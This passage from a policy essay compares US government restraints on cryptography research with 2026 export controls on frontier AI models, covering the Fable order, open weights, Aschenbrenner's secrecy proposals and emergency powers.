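Government testers in 2026 can run a model and measure what it does, whereas the NSA's readers in 1981 had to guess how foreign governments would react to a paper. Others can repeat the test, as Anthropic did when it reproduced the Fable 5 results on weaker models. But the tests under the June order are classified, so a developer may not know in advance what would alarm officials, just as cryptographers were not told which subjects the NSA considered sensitive. A cryptographer who disagreed with the NSA could ask a committee of five for a second opinion, while Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that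 had issued the order.

The larger difference is in the consequences of refusing. The NSA threatened uncooperative authors with export law, but its review stayed voluntary. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused one informal request and lost the use of its two best models within hours. A company with hundreds of millions of users also has more to lose from such an order than a professor trying to publish one paper.

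None of these systems requires a scientist to submit a paper or lets an official block one. The June order concerns access to models, and the accord concerns how companies train and deploy them. But a developer that publishes its model's weights is releasing a product and publishing research at the same time. If such a developer joined the June order's voluntary system, giving the government up to 30 days of access could delay a publication that other researchers were waiting to use. If it declined, it would have to judge whether an export letter was likely to arrive before it posted the weights.

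## Where the comparison between cryptography and AI holds

The government's attempts to restrain cryptography mostly failed for practical reasons. George Davida and Adi Shamir had already circulated their work, newspapers publicized the inventors' complaints, and by the 1990s companies wanted to sell encryption abroad. Some of these conditions apply to AI research papers, but fewer apply to frontier models whose developers keep the weights secret.

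| Feature | Cryptography, 1977–2000 | Papers on AI methods | Unpublished frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What let officials act | A patent application, an export or a grant | The same, but export rules exempt published papers | Export of the weights and, in June 2026, foreigners' use of the model |
| Already public? | Often | Yes, once posted | No |
| Who does the work | A few dozen academics, later software companies | Universities and companies in many countries | A few large companies |
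| Cost | Low | Low for small experiments | Very high |
| Can foreigners repeat it? | Yes | Usually | Yes, if they have enough chips |
| Commercial demand | Strong for products that officials restricted | Companies often profit from secrecy | Strong for access, weak for publication |
| Does openness improve security? | Yes, for ciphers | Yes, for methods of making models safer | Outside testing helps, but publishing weights also helps attackers |

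### Cost and commercial interests

Carl Nicolai's group developed its voice scrambler for $33,000, and Martin Hellman's students needed little more than mathematics. Training a leading AI model takes far more resources. The withdrawn rule on model weights set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Reaching it would take 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than nine months.

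The largest AI models are easier to control than ciphers were. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two of them with one letter to Anthropic. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the legal theory novel, though Rozenshtein thought the department's authority was plausible. The NSA could not have stopped public cryptography this way, because any good mathematician could write the next paper. AI research that needs only a small model can't be stopped this way either.

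AI companies also want different things than the professors of the 1970s did. Davida and Hellman wanted to publish, so secrecy went against their interests. An AI company usually profits from hiding its training methods, and might gladly agree to keep one secret if officials asked. It has much more reason to resist losing customers. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea". But he objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

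### Why ciphers gain from publication

A good cipher's security depends on keeping its key secret, so the designer loses little by publishing the method and gets free criticism from everyone who tries to break it. For example, a designer who relied on hiding the wiring of a shift register could learn from an outsider that a short stretch of key stream reveals the wiring, and replace the device before anyone used it.

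Secret expertise can improve a cipher too. The NSA apparently strengthened the Data Encryption Standard against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that studies how changes in a message affect the encrypted result. Outsiders could not tell why the agency had changed the design, but they could keep testing the cipher because it was public. Businesses came to rely on it, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it, according to the National Research Council.

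Publishing a cipher leaves the key with its user, but publishing a model's weights gives away the whole model, including its safeguards. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in a 2025 New York Times podcast, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that users of a published model can fairly easily remove safeguards such as a refusal to help develop a biological weapon. If a researcher later discovers a dangerous ability in the model, the developer can't recall the copies. People with a broken cipher can switch to a better one, but nobody can make an attacker give up an old model.

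Outside attacks can still improve safeguards. After Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic could apply its new filter to every user at once because it had not published the weights. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of outside testing without publishing weights, if they give testers enough access.

The same distinction applies to training methods. If a developer publishes a method for making models refuse dangerous requests, outsiders can look for ways to defeat it. If the developer publishes a cheaper way to train models, outsiders may correct its mistakes, but publication mainly makes training cheaper for everyone, including adversaries.

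Published weights also let researchers study a model and build on it without asking the developer's permission. The Biden administration asked for public comments and reported in July 2024 that it did not yet have evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended continued monitoring because the balance of risks and benefits could change as models improved.

### Defending open models with the encryption cases

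In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared restrictions on AI models to the encryption controls it had challenged in the 1990s. It argued that both raise the same free-speech concerns, and that depriving the public of the best AI "threatens our rights without making us any safer".

The free-speech argument is strongest for a developer who wants to publish, as Daniel Bernstein did. It is weaker for Fable 5, because Anthropic was selling access to a model whose weights it kept secret. Weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code is.

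Some people who defend computer systems support EFF's claim about safety. A model that finds software flaws can help them fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. LMG Security (2026) cited an open letter in which 54 security leaders asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls on Fable 5. They were protesting the loss of a closed model, so their letter supports wide access more directly than it supports publishing weights.

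### Marc Andreessen's account

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Donald Trump in 2024, says Biden administration officials told him that they could make the mathematics of AI secret. In a December 2024 interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he said he had told officials in May 2024 that they could not restrict mathematics that was already public. He said they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

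In a second interview, in January 2025, Andreessen recalled an official saying that the government would, if necessary, "do that for math or A.I. going forward", Mind Matters reported. His business partner Ben Horowitz told a similar story in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He said that when he argued that restricting AI models amounted to outlawing mathematics, an official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s.

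Two people who say they heard the remark agree on its substance, but they are partners who invest in technology companies and wanted lighter regulation. Neither named the official in these accounts. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reports that they had said they met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, but that does not show that either man made the remark. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that nobody knew how the other participants remembered the meetings.

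Andreessen also claimed that the administration planned to confine AI to two or three large companies. Buchanan, who had met Andreessen once, responded by citing the administration's measures to encourage competition. Altman said he had heard of no such plan, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Neither response addressed the remark about mathematics. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that in March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote "True" in response to a video of Andreessen's claims. His endorsement isn't independent evidence of what officials said.

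An official could have said this in a heated argument, with no plan to act on it. Two months after the meetings, the administration declined to recommend restricting open weights, and its January 2025 rule on model weights exempted published ones. The analogy with physics also leaves out that Congress made nuclear weapons information secret by statute. Congress has passed no similar law for AI, and the NSA never obtained one for cryptography.

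Horowitz argued that nuclear secrecy had no benefit, because the Soviet Union copied the American bomb part for part. This shows that spies can defeat secrecy, but delaying the Soviet bomb by a few years might still have been worthwhile. Horowitz also wondered whether classification had slowed progress in fundamental physics, but admitted he did not know what the government had hidden.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

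Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies needed government help to protect their work from Chinese espionage. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. An employee can also give away an important training method in a short conversation.

Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to such secrets, although probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He wanted the government to investigate researchers' backgrounds, monitor them, limit their freedom to leave and have them work in secure rooms. Companies would keep their models in data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. He argued that only the government had the necessary expertise and the power to threaten people with prison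 for leaking.

He estimated that better methods make computing power go about 3.2 times as far each year (half an order of magnitude). At that rate, a rival two years behind needs ten times the computing power to keep up, and one four years behind needs 100 times. But if the rival discovers the same methods within six months, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.8. The value of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody else has the same idea.

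The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides some evidence on this. It released an unusually efficient model in December 2024 and a reasoning model in January 2025, about half a year after Aschenbrenner's essay. Buchanan said the White House had followed the company since late 2023 and read its papers. He attributed its progress to talented engineers doing the same kind of work as American engineers. He recalled that DeepSeek's chief executive had described a lack of advanced chips, more than of money or talent, as the company's biggest obstacle.

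If Buchanan was right, hiding American methods would have delayed DeepSeek less than denying it chips would have. Aschenbrenner could reply that some of the methods might have leaked, as he had warned, and outsiders cannot easily tell a leak from an independent discovery. Either way, an American secrecy order cannot hide a method once DeepSeek has published it.

Others objected that strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner answered that working at 90 percent of full speed was better than losing the whole lead to spies. A 10 percent slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so by this reasoning secrecy is worthwhile if it delays rivals by more than that. This is a strong argument for protecting weights, which a rival cannot reproduce from an idea alone, but a weaker one for protecting methods that several laboratories are about to find. The slowdown could also exceed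 10 percent if researchers had to work in isolation.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is graphite. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and had no American result to check his against. The Germans turned to heavy water, a decision that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project.

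That relies heavily on one measurement, but the story shows how secrecy can preserve a rival's mistake. American silence also had a drawback, since the missing papers alerted the Soviet physicist Flyorov. Many more people work on AI today than worked on fission in 1940, so somebody would probably correct an error like Bothe's much sooner.

The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous race Aschenbrenner describes more likely. This is plausible because a foreign government that saw American laboratories put under military guard might speed up its own program. Yet companies would need to protect their weights from criminals and terrorists even without such a race. The government also has not closely followed the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that looser export controls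 and commercial deals departed from it.

Most of Aschenbrenner's proposals concern secrets that companies already want to keep. The government could help Google guard its model weights without stopping a professor in Wisconsin from publishing a paper. The cryptography dispute is a better precedent for disputes over academic publishing than for the protection of company secrets.

### What outsiders can check

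Davida and Nicolai got their orders lifted partly because they could complain in public. Anthropic also made the Fable order public at once, and Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter four days later. The company Legion Legaltech sued the following week, according to Harvard Law Review. Officials could hardly have hidden an order that took a product away from so many people. But customers would not notice an order restricting an unreleased model or a training method, and a company that preferred secrecy might not object to one.

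Because the order was publicized, outsiders could see how little review it had received. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary license applications, but he said these letters do not need their approval.

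S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler defended the decision, saying it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly made policy through private letters to companies instead of open rules that applied equally to everyone. Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert LMG Security knew to have read the report behind the order, argued that the controls harmed American cyber defense.

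Officials have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards can help attackers until the developer fixes the problem. But the developer can share the report with a few trusted people first and publish it afterward. Judges, members of Congress and outside experts with security clearances could also examine the evidence in private. In 1979, Inman similarly proposed a special court for restrictions on cryptography.

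Private reviewers cannot tell the public what they saw, so everyone else has to trust them, much as the Public Cryptography Study Group had to trust the NSA. Employees might notice a problem that the reviewers missed, but under Aschenbrenner's proposal they could face prison for revealing secrets.

Mistakes in AI could also affect more people. A weak secret cipher mainly exposes its users' messages, but a model that helps attackers break into computers can harm people who have never used it. Those people have a strong interest in independent testing, even if the developer and the government both prefer secrecy.

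### How war or an emergency would change the balance

A delay of a few months might be worth much more in war than in peacetime. Researchers would probably accept restrictions more readily, as American newspapers did in the Second World War. But officials also become more willing to impose secrecy, as the Commissioner of Patents did in 1941. Judges and members of Congress are more likely to defer to the president, so mistakes could last longer.

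A president can declare an emergency even without a war, and doing so may prolong patent secrecy orders. It also gives him other powers, such as restricting dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Harvard Law Review has considered. The Treasury has already used the act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. A president might therefore use it to cut off foreign customers from American models, even if a court decided that using a model was not an export.

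The law's Berman Amendment bars the president from using these powers to control "informational materials". A research paper is a clear example, and Legion Legaltech argued that Fable and its answers qualified too. An existing emergency order on communications technology would not help the government much, because it was designed for imports. The law would therefore be a poor tool for stopping a scientist from publishing, even in an emergency.

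An emergency over competition in AI would also have no obvious end. Truman's emergency over the Korean War outlasted the fighting by decades. Rivals may discover an AI training method within months, so a restriction that lasted as long as the emergency could still bar American researchers from publishing an idea after foreign laboratories had published it.
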